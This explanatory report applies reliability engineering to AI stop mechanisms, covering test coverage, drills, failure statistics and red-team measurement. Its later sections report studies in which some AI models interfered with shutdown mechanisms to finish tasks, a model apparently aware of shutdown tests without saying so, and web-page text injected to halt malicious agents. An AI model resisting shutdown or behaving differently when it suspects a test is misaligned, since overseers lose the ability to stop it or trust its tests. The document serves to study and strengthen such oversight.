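Testing daily instead of monthly takes 30 times as much work and barely changes the total. Raising coverage to 99% while still testing monthly would reduce the total to 0.7%.

Gaps in test coverage often come from the way organisations divide the work. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* describes how a plant may test all its pressure sensors in one campaign and all its emergency valves in another. An AI company could likewise have one team test the monitor's alerts and another test the stop command, while nobody tests whether an alert reaches the person who can give the command.

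A test can also end too early. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power. A test of an emergency power cut-off that ended once grid power was cut would have passed both times, even though the computers were still on.

### Partial tests

A full test of an emergency valve often requires shutting down part or all of the plant, which is expensive, and stopping and restarting a plant carries risks. Operators therefore supplement full tests with partial-stroke tests, which move the valve perhaps 15% or 20% of the way closed and then return it. This shows whether the valve is stuck without disturbing production.

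Rausand and Lundteigen work out the coverage of such a test by listing the ways a valve can fail and judging how well a partial movement would reveal each one.

| Hidden failure | Share of all hidden failures | Chance that a partial test can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Closes too slowly | 24% | 70% |
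| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives 65%. A ten-question checklist on how far the test's readings can be trusted gives a score of 89%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a coverage of about 58%.

In another of their examples, a valve that fails once in a million hours gets a full test every year and a partial test every two months. With full tests alone, its average PFD would be about 1 in 230. Adding partial tests improves this to 1 in 680 at the 80% coverage they assume in this example, but only to 1 in 440 at 58% coverage.

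Even a full test can have low coverage. In a worked example from the consultancy exida, *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, a full-stroke test reveals only 60% of hidden dangerous failures, or 1,188 out of 1,980 per billion hours. Adding partial tests lowers the full test's coverage, because they catch some of the failures it would have found. If they caught 700 of the 1,188, the full test could reveal only 488 of the remaining 1,280, or 38%. An analyst who used the original coverage for both tests would count some failures twice.

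Rausand and Lundteigen's figures combine failure records with expert judgement, which is a weak basis for a number that affects the result so much. Coverage is easier to measure directly in software. A company could plant known faults in a copy of its stop mechanism and count how many the routine test reveals. If the test found 45 out of 50, the company could be 95% confident that coverage for faults like these was at least 80%. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and somebody other than the test's designers should choose them.

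A safeguard can also keep passing tests while its margin shrinks. A valve's actuator may weaken while the valve becomes harder to move, so Chemical Processing argues that tests need to assess the remaining margin. Tests of a stop command can do this by recording how long each stop takes. If the time rises from 20 seconds to 50 against a limit of 60, the command has passed every test but may fail the next one.

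For an AI system, a simple partial test is to start a harmless job and stop it with the real command. This would reveal expired credentials, missing permissions and broken network connections. It would not show whether the command works when thousands of jobs are running, or whether it stops copies on another company's servers.

Some designs reduce the need for testing by making failures obvious. In OpenAI's Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, software checks that a job still has permission to run when it requests output from a model. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software refuses all such requests if Control Room breaks down, until someone restores it. Staff would notice that within minutes. A fault that let a stopped job keep its permission would stay hidden, so the company would still need to stop jobs as a test.

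### Drills on live computing systems

Large internet companies test their defences by breaking their own systems. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes DiRT as an annual exercise that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. A technical team designs the largest failures and causes them on live systems. The organisers bar leaders and key experts from helping, to find out whether everyone else can cope. Staff in a command centre monitor all the tests, and every test needs a plan to reverse it.

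In one exercise, the team simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the campus. Some engineers had planned to move their services to their office workstations, which were now unreachable. Losing the data centre also disrupted the systems that check people's identities, and most teams could not log in to their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over emergency duty, but redirecting the alerts to them depended on a system that was down. A system for approving business decisions moved to a backup, but the approvers were all at the disconnected headquarters, and only they could change who could approve them.

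An AI stop mechanism could easily have the same faults. If an engineer must log in to give the stop command, the test should include the login system. It should also include the list of people who can authorise a stop, because an approval chain can fail even when all the software works.

The human procedures worked badly at first. When Google first tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people tried to join at the next drill, but the line could hold only 40. In another test, data centre staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel without their usual approvers. They did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

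Netflix routinely uses a tool called Chaos Monkey to shut down randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, which pushes engineers to build software that survives the loss. Software can pass this test by automatically moving its work to another server, but the same behaviour could keep a harmful AI job running after somebody has tried to stop it. A company can use Netflix's method to test a stop mechanism, but it has to count the test as a success only if the job stays stopped.

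Google's drill team starts its drills without warning, according to Business Insider. There seems to be no published comparison of announced and unannounced drills, but the argument for surprise is strong. When people know when a drill will start, they are at their desks with the plan open and have already agreed to stop the system. An announced drill therefore tests little more than the shutdown command and the search for stray copies. In the invented fault tree, those two steps fail about 3% of the time, while the whole chain fails 17% of the time.

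Surprise drills may lead staff to mistake a real emergency for a drill. The company can reduce this risk by telling only the drill team about each drill and requiring everyone else to treat every alert as real.

Even good drills are limited by what their designers can imagine. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Kripa Krishnan, who led DiRT, told Network Computing that the storm "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

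### How tests and false alarms do harm

DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. Partial-stroke tests wear out valve parts and add equipment that can itself fail. In one of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples, a faulty timer does not reopen the valve after a test, so the valve closes completely.

If each test also takes the safeguard out of service for a time *d*, testing adds *d*/τ to the average PFD. The total, λτ/2 + *d*/τ, is lowest when τ = √(2*d*/λ). For the mechanism with one hidden fault in ten years and a test that disables it for an hour, the best interval is about 17 days, which gives an average PFD of about 1 in 210. Daily tests would raise the PFD above 4%, because the mechanism would be unavailable for one hour in every 24. A company could avoid this by keeping a second stop channel in service during each test.

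Restarting operations after a safeguard has paused them can also cause failures. An incident report by OpenAI (2026) describes a disruption on 4 March 2026 that began with a circuit breaker, a protective mechanism, which had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took many of the engines that run the models out of service. Requests to several models slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand.

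The pause seems to have worked, and the damage came from ending it. A drill that stops a job for two minutes would probably never reveal such a problem, because few changes would have time to build up. Some drills should therefore last hours and include the return to normal service. OpenAI said it would add safeguards against running large batches of queued actions after a long pause and make the state of its circuit breakers easier to see.

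Costly restarts and frequent false alarms both make people slower to order a stop. Suppose real emergencies occur twice a year and false alarms once a week. Only one alarm in 27 is then real, so a manager who waits for more information will nearly always be right. If the habit of waiting doubled the share of late decisions in the invented fault tree, from 10% to 20%, the chain's PFD would rise from 17% to 26%. A more sensitive monitor could therefore make the whole mechanism less reliable by raising more false alarms, even if it missed fewer real problems.

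### A drill programme for an AI stop mechanism

No single drill can be both frequent and realistic, so a company needs several kinds. The table shows a possible programme of drills and the 95% upper confidence bound on the PFD after one year, calculated with the formulas for a series of tests with zero or one failures.

| Drill | What it tests | Frequency | Bound with no failures | Bound with one failure |
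|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a harmless job | The command machinery | Hourly | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Stop a real research job | The command, stray copies and restarts | Weekly | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Unannounced simulated emergency | The whole chain, including people | Monthly | 22% | 34% |
| Shut down a whole site | Scale, backup power and recovery | Yearly | 95% | No bound |

The yearly shutdown provides almost no statistical evidence about the PFD. It is meant to reveal faults that the smaller drills cannot detect, so it corresponds to the overhaul in the coverage formula.

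If all 24 hourly tests in a day would succeed or fail together, they count as one test, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.8% instead of 0.03%. The company should therefore rotate the tests among clusters, command channels and levels of load.

A computer should pick the job and the hour for the weekly drills at random to match the expected operational profile, including nights, weekends and jobs spread over two cloud providers. If stopping a workload could hurt someone, as with a model that a hospital relies on, the company can run the drill on a duplicate.

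To simulate an emergency, the drill team could run a harmless job that does something the monitor should flag, such as trying to contact a forbidden address that the team controls. The team then measures the time from that action to the alert, the decision to shut down, the shutdown command, the last copy stopping, the confirmation and the return to normal service.

The company should write down what counts as a failure before the first drill. A strict definition would include any drill in which:

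- the last copy stops after the time limit;
- a copy survives, or starts again during the period when it should stay off;
- someone confirms the stop while a copy is still running;
- the stop succeeds only because the drill team helped;
- a team withdraws its workload because it expects the stop to fail.

The last rule comes from Google, which lets teams excuse a service from a test they know it would fail, but counts the service as having failed. Without that rule, the weakest systems would be left out of the results and the pass rate would rise.

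A year of monthly emergency drills without a failure would not be enough to show that the whole chain meets safety integrity level 1, which requires a PFD below 10%. Weekly drills could show this after 29 successes in a row, which would take about seven months. The company can also learn more from each drill by using the measured times instead of only counting passes. Suppose the 12 monthly decision times match the earlier lognormal example, in which about 1% of decisions miss a one-hour limit. Counting passes gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of late decisions, while fitting a lognormal curve to the times gives a bound of about 10%. The 10% bound depends on the curve being right about unusually slow decisions, which 12 drills can't confirm.

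### Published results and legal requirements

No AI developer appears to have published the results of stop drills, and no regulator appears to require them. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of its output, but this doesn't measure how often stops succeed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A record of drills, including the failed ones, would be useful evidence in such a document.

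Neither the *AI Kill Switch Act* nor the published summary of California's recommendations mentions drills, although the summary calls for independent safety testing throughout a model's development and use. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, recommends holding a discussion exercise, then a live drill where feasible, and recording any failures.

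The post also describes an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would widen incident reporting and introduce civil penalties for near misses. If a failed drill counted as a near miss, the companies that tested most would face the most penalties, which would give them a reason to run fewer or easier drills. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to report failed drills without penalizing the failures.

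## Experiments on how AI models behave when stopped

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, may finish up when it is told to stop, or it may carry on regardless. A drill that stops a harmless job doesn't test for this, because the job doesn't respond to being stopped. How much the agent's response affects the probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on how the stop works.

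### When the model's behaviour counts

Suppose a company stops an agent by sending it a message telling it to finish. The machinery fails to deliver the message with probability *m*. If the message arrives, the model fails to comply with probability *q*. The stop command then fails with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)

If *m* is 1% and *q* is 5%, this is about 6%. In the invented fault tree with a single command channel, it would raise the total probability of failure from 17% to 21%. The same term appears if the stop program runs on a computer that the agent controls, because the stop works only if the agent does not interfere with the program.

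OpenAI's Control Room stops a job by cutting off its supply of model output, which doesn't require the model's cooperation. For a stop like this, the command step doesn't depend on *q*. The model's behaviour can still affect other steps, such as whether anyone detects the problem in time.

A company can also ask the agent to stop, then cut it off 30 seconds later if it is still running. This gives a cooperative agent time to save its work, and an agent that ignores the request delays the stop by 30 seconds instead of preventing it.

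### Why one prompt says little about another

Researchers can measure *q* by putting a model through the same simulated shutdown many times. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, at rates that differed greatly between models and between wordings of the instructions. The highest reported rate was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%).

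That interval is narrow because it covers only repetitions of one prompt (the text given to a model) with one model. More repetitions would narrow it further but would not show the rate for a different wording. Likewise, a company that measured a reassuring rate of 1% just as precisely would not know the rate for the next wording its staff used.

Rewording a harmful request, even without trying to get past a model's safeguards, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, after having a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording.

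Suppose a company tests ten wordings of a stop instruction 100 times each, and the model fails to comply 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 12 and 30 times. Pooling the 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. But if every wording had a true failure rate of 5%, the ten counts would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 from chance alone. Their actual standard deviation is 9.5, so most of the variation comes from differences between the wordings.

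A hierarchical model represents both kinds of variation. At the upper level, each wording has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution. At the lower level, the runs with that wording fail at random at its rate. Fitting a beta distribution to the mean and spread of these ten counts gives *a* ≈ 0.22 and *b* ≈ 4.25, which changes the picture in two ways:

- The average rate is only as certain as if the company had made about 52 independent runs, so its interval widens to roughly 1% to 15%.
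- A new wording has an even chance of a rate below 0.8%, but one wording in 20 would have a rate above 25%.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because ten wordings are too few to establish the shape of the distribution. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 100 wordings would give as much information as about 380 independent runs, instead of 52. The company should therefore add wordings, tasks and situations before it adds repetitions.

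Counting near-duplicates as separate tests causes the same error on a smaller scale. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, gave a very small model 192 scenarios, half of them about shutdown, and ran each one twice with the order of the two possible answers swapped. Davaripour treats the 384 results as correlated pairs rather than independent samples. The experiment also recorded only which written answer the model preferred, which is weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task.

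### KILLBENCH: stopping an agent from outside

Sometimes the people who need to stop an agent have no access to the model or the servers running it. A website's operator, for example, may find someone else's agent collecting personal data from the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025, revised 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a web page can halt such an agent. Although the text comes from outside the agent, it works only if the agent acts on it, so the result still depends on the model's behaviour.

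The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts, made by rewriting 55 requests in ten styles. They cover eight kinds of harm, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The agents act only on copies of websites in a closed test environment. Lee and colleagues tested agents that read text, agents that also read images, agents set up to be harder to stop, and an agent using an altered Qwen model that had lost its safety training. The other three kinds used Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6.

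The stop message always appeared on the second page the agent visited. The main measure is the share of agents that stopped as soon as they encountered the message, before doing anything harmful, excluding those that had already refused the task. Lee and colleagues also gave 250 legitimate tasks to agents using GPT-5.2 to measure how often the same messages caused a spurious trip.

| Stop message | Malicious agents that stopped | Legitimate tasks completed |
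|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Text refined automatically by trial and error | 47% | 22% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised on another model | 4% | 48% |

Stopping rates varied widely between models. Across all four messages, agents using GPT-5.2 stopped 46% of the time and those using Gemma4 only 9%. The highest rate for a single result was 98%, for an image-reading agent using Grok-4.3. An agent using a model with its safety training removed still stopped 39% of the time when shown the refined text, but almost never when shown the legal warning.

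Even the best result corresponds to a PFD of about 1 in 53, and the average result for the best message corresponds to a PFD above 50%. Neither figure includes delivery failures, because the test ensured that every agent still working received the message. If an agent using the best combination saw the message only 80% of the time, the stop would succeed 78% of the time.

Lee and colleagues ran each combination once. If the 550 prompts were independent, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the ten versions of each request tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as 13 points. The differences between models are much larger than that, but the one-point gap between the two best messages could easily be due to chance.

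The benchmark covers only web agents, and it records whether an agent stopped, not whether it caused any harm. Lee and colleagues describe stops by the company running the model as reliable, but they did not test them. A message on a web page may help someone who has no other way to intervene, but it is a poor substitute for a stop that the company can enforce.

### Raising the stress until something fails

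If tests under ordinary conditions produce no failures, they give only an upper bound on the probability of failure. Susceptibility testing makes the conditions harder in steps, which gives more information from the same number of runs. Engineers use this approach to estimate how well buildings and equipment will withstand earthquakes.

For a stop mechanism, the stress might be the number of jobs that must stop at once, the load on the network, or how close an agent is to finishing its task. The tester runs many trials at each level, records the share that fail, and fits a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at every level of stress. A common choice assumes that the stress needed to cause a failure, called the capacity, follows a lognormal distribution:

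*P*(failure at stress *s*) = Φ(ln(*s*/*M*)/β)

*M* is the median capacity, the stress at which half the trials fail. β is the standard deviation of the logarithm of capacity, and a small β makes the curve steep. This β is unrelated to the common-cause β in fault trees. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

A mechanism with a median capacity of 10 units and a β of 0.5 fails about 8% of the time at a stress of 5 units. The logarithm ln(5/10) is −0.69, and dividing it by 0.5 gives −1.39. About 8% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value.

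The company then has to weight the curve by how often each level of stress will occur. The table uses invented shares.

| Stress | Share of demands | Probability of failure | Contribution to the PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units | 90% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 5 units | 9% | 8% | 0.75% |
| 20 units | 1% | 92% | 0.92% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.9% |

The rarest and most severe demands contribute almost half of the total. A company that tested only at 2.5 units would expect one failure in 360 demands, but the true rate is one in 52.

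The method is much less reliable below the lowest stress at which the tester has seen failures. A logistic curve, another common choice, can match the lognormal curve at 5, 10 and 20 units, but at 1 unit the lognormal curve gives a failure probability of about 1 in 480,000 and the logistic curve about 1 in 2,900. A hundred trials at each of the three higher levels could not show which curve is right. Both curves also fall towards zero as the stress does, so neither allows for a design fault that makes the stop fail even at low stress.

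In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the outputs of the language model Qwen 3 4B with those of a variant that rarely refuses harmful requests, changing the mix in steps. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests where compliance was common, then extrapolated the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate was nearly linear over the range they used.

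To check the method, Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. This is good evidence that the method can rank requests by risk, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are accurate. The researchers also warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

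### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A company might test a model on 1,000 prompts before releasing it to people who will send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how bad the worst of those millions will be. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour on one attempt. This can be informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because it distinguishes a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour from one with a 1 in a million chance.

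Their Gumbel-tail method draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, a graph of the right quantities is a straight line in the extreme tail. The steps below use natural logarithms.

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
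2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* does.
3. For the ten highest scores, estimate *S*(ψ), the share of all prompts that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points: log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. One prompt in *n* exceeds the score at which *S* = 1/*n*. Solving for that score gives *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
6. Convert the score back to a probability: *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

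Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 5 with the sign of *b* reversed. The version here matches the preceding line in their paper and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4, and extending it gives the following forecasts.

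| Size of deployment | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts | 0.6% |
| 100,000 prompts | 2% |
| 1,000,000 prompts | 5% |

The method forecasts the highest failure probability among the prompts, so these figures are not PFDs, which are averages over all demands. The average here would be far lower than 5%, because nearly all the prompts have tiny failure probabilities. The highest probability matters more if somebody might send the worst prompt repeatedly.

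Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance of at least one failure among *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of causing a failure, that chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance, by estimating the probabilities the test was too small to measure.

The main test of the Gumbel-tail method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted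 a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

The experiment closest to a shutdown used multiple-choice questions, some about whether a model would avoid actions that took it offline and others about gaining power or copying itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular use, to see which versions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick the undesirable answer. In cases where no test prompt had made that answer the likelier one, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The forecast of how often system prompts would produce such an answer was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000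 for the simpler method.

A factor-of-11 error spans more than one safety integrity level, so a forecast like this is too imprecise to certify a stop mechanism, though it could help a company decide where to look for problems. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts came from the same source as the real ones. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and their method gives no margin of error. A model's answers to questions about shutdown may differ from its behaviour as an agent.

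### Estimating a risk without finding an example

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes using a model's structure to estimate the probability that it will act catastrophically, even if nobody can find an input that makes it do so. Suppose that a model acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure directly by sampling.

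One version of the idea starts with a probability distribution over inputs, approximates the distribution of the numbers in each successive layer of the model, and ends with an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic output. The approximations can be badly wrong. In one of the center's examples, a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the answers match. They always do, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. Fault-tree analysts make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of failures that share a cause.

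*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Extrapolating from the model's internal numbers worked better than plain sampling, and importance sampling worked best of the three.

In importance sampling, the tester draws cases from an altered source in which failures are frequent, then corrects for the alteration. The tester weights each failure by the case's probability under the original source divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 altered runs fail, and each failing run was 10,000 times less likely under the original source. The estimated failure probability is 50/500 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about 300,000 runs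 without a failure just to establish an upper bound at that level.

### What later work has found

The Gumbel-tail forecasts have done poorly on at least one set of real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic messages from real users and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In the original experiments, the forecasts were more often too high.

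Part of the error is random noise from having few high scores, and part arises when the true tail bends away from a straight line. The most serious problem for safety occurs when real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed. If such prompts make up one in 100 million, a test of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Similarly, a set of stop tests with no network outages would miss failures that occur only during outages.

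Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Such training could make forecasts more useful, but they acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk. They suggest checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

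Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of eliciting a harmful answer from a model using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They did this by creating a less safe version of the same model and using it for importance sampling. They also show that testing one answer per prompt is too few, because Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

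The researchers then used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. The random split put versions of the same request in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the response to an unfamiliar request. The technique also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

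An outside tester usually lacks such access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies. It selects the prompts that produce the worst replies, for example the worst tenth, generates more prompts like them, selects the worst tenth again, and multiplies the probabilities. Four steps reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long outputs. The probabilities apply to prompts that the method generates, so they are useful for comparing models but do not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

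The best estimator depends on which errors are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that their new method usually performed best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to rely on a stop mechanism should normally prefer to overestimate the probability of failure. Some methods return an estimate of exactly zero when they find no failures, but this does not show that the PFD is zero.

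ARC has turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats random sampling without running any samples, but only for wide, simple networks with random weights, before any training. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, the group conjectures that analyzing a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. If that proved true for large trained models, it would be a major advance for estimating rare failures, but no company can use the approach for that purpose yet.

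### When a model suspects a test

All these experiments rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it would in a real emergency. A model that recognises tests might comply with a shutdown during them but not at other times.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *w* of tests and always complies in those. In the other tests, as in a real emergency, it fails to comply with probability *q*. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − *w*)*q*. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 1%, so the upper bound on *q* is 1%/(1 − *w*).

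| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on *q* after 300 successes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% |

Occasional recognition therefore does little damage, but a model that nearly always recognises a test makes the record almost worthless.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the concern is realistic. Lee and colleagues write that audits of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release, documented that the model was aware of being tested in shutdown scenarios but did not say so. They give no rate, so the finding does not supply a value for *w*. Awareness alone also does not show that the model would have acted differently in a real shutdown. But if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests will miss some cases.

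The best response is to test on real work, as the weekly drills on randomly chosen research jobs would. Each job is ordinary work until the stop arrives, so the model has no earlier signs of a test to notice. The company can also run the same simulated shutdown in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the model complies 99% of the time with the signs and 90% without them, the 90% figure is the better guide to how it would behave in an emergency. Equal rates would be less informative, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

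ARC suggests using a model's mistakes to detect whether it would act badly outside tests. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will probably fail to recognise one occasionally, so it should be more likely to act badly in a test than a model with no tendency to act badly. An estimator sensitive enough to detect a tiny probability could tell the two apart without anyone seeing a failure. Testers could also make such mistakes more likely by widening the range of inputs, for example by adding random variation to the training data. ARC concedes that this would not catch a model that acts badly only in one particular situation that the testers do not know about or cannot reproduce.

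A model may behave better in tests than elsewhere. This doesn't affect whether a forced stop works once triggered, because a forced stop doesn't depend on the model complying. But if a company uses such a model's test behaviour to set its monitor's alarm threshold, the monitor may raise the alarm too late or not at all.

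## Tests by people trying to defeat the safeguard

A red team is a group that an organisation asks to attack its own defences. Red teams provide the best evidence about failures that an opponent causes, but their success rate is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

A PFD is an average over the demands a safeguard will meet. Suppose a stop mechanism works in 99 of 100 equally common situations and always fails in the other one. Its PFD is 1 in 100, but an opponent who knows which situation makes it fail succeeds every time. One who has to try the situations one by one, and can do so without getting caught, succeeds after about 50 attempts on average and 100 at most. A red team that stopped after ten of those attempts would have a 90% chance of finding nothing.

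Attackers also differ in skill. If half the testers succeed 1% of the time and the other half 39% of the time, the average of 20% doesn't describe either group. The opponent who matters most is probably more like the more skilled half.

### Stating the effort

A red team can still measure how often a specified kind of attempt succeeds, how long the first success takes, and how likely further effort is to find something new. The description of the attempt should include the testers' skill, knowledge, access and time. If experienced testers with the design documents and eight hours per attempt succeed in 6 of 20 attempts, the estimated success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 54%, and applies only to attackers like them.

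The failure rate also depends on what the testers try to do, so results from different tasks can't be combined into one failure rate for "security". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently sent undercover investigators into veterans' medical facilities. According to Government Executive (2026), staff failed to notice or respond in 25 of 26 tests in which an investigator drank from what looked like a bottle of alcohol. Investigators got into nonpublic areas at eight of 16 facilities.

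Estimates of the average time to first success need to account for testers who run out of time. Suppose ten testers get 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 6, 15, 22 and 35 hours, and the other six run out of time. Averaging the four successes gives 19.5 hours, which is far too low because it leaves out the 240 hours the other six worked. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the best estimate of the average is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 318/4, which is about 80 hours. The 95% interval runs from about 31 to 290 hours.

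On the same assumption, an attacker with 100 hours would succeed 72% of the time, although nobody tested beyond 40 hours. Ten independent attackers working at the same rate would have their first success after about eight hours on average, and could then tell others how they did it. Attackers who learn as they go become more likely to succeed in each successive hour.

### Airport checkpoints

In 2015, undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to officials quoted in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Government officials confirmed the count to CNN, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), but the full results remain secret. If the tests were independent, the 95% interval for the checkpoints' failure rate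 is 88% to 99%.

The testers worked for the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. How to interpret the 96% depends on how skilled they were. Two years earlier, the TSA's head, John Pistole, had called red-team testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the agency's protocols were. But in *TSA*, Inspector General Roth (2015) told Congress that his testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". If so, the 96% is a rate for fairly unskilled attackers, and skilled ones would almost certainly do at least as well.

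Roth also said that the tests covered eight airports, not the dozens in the press reports, and that the results were consistent across all eight. Seventy tests at eight airports could easily have been equivalent to far fewer independent tests, but the consistent results make this less of a concern.

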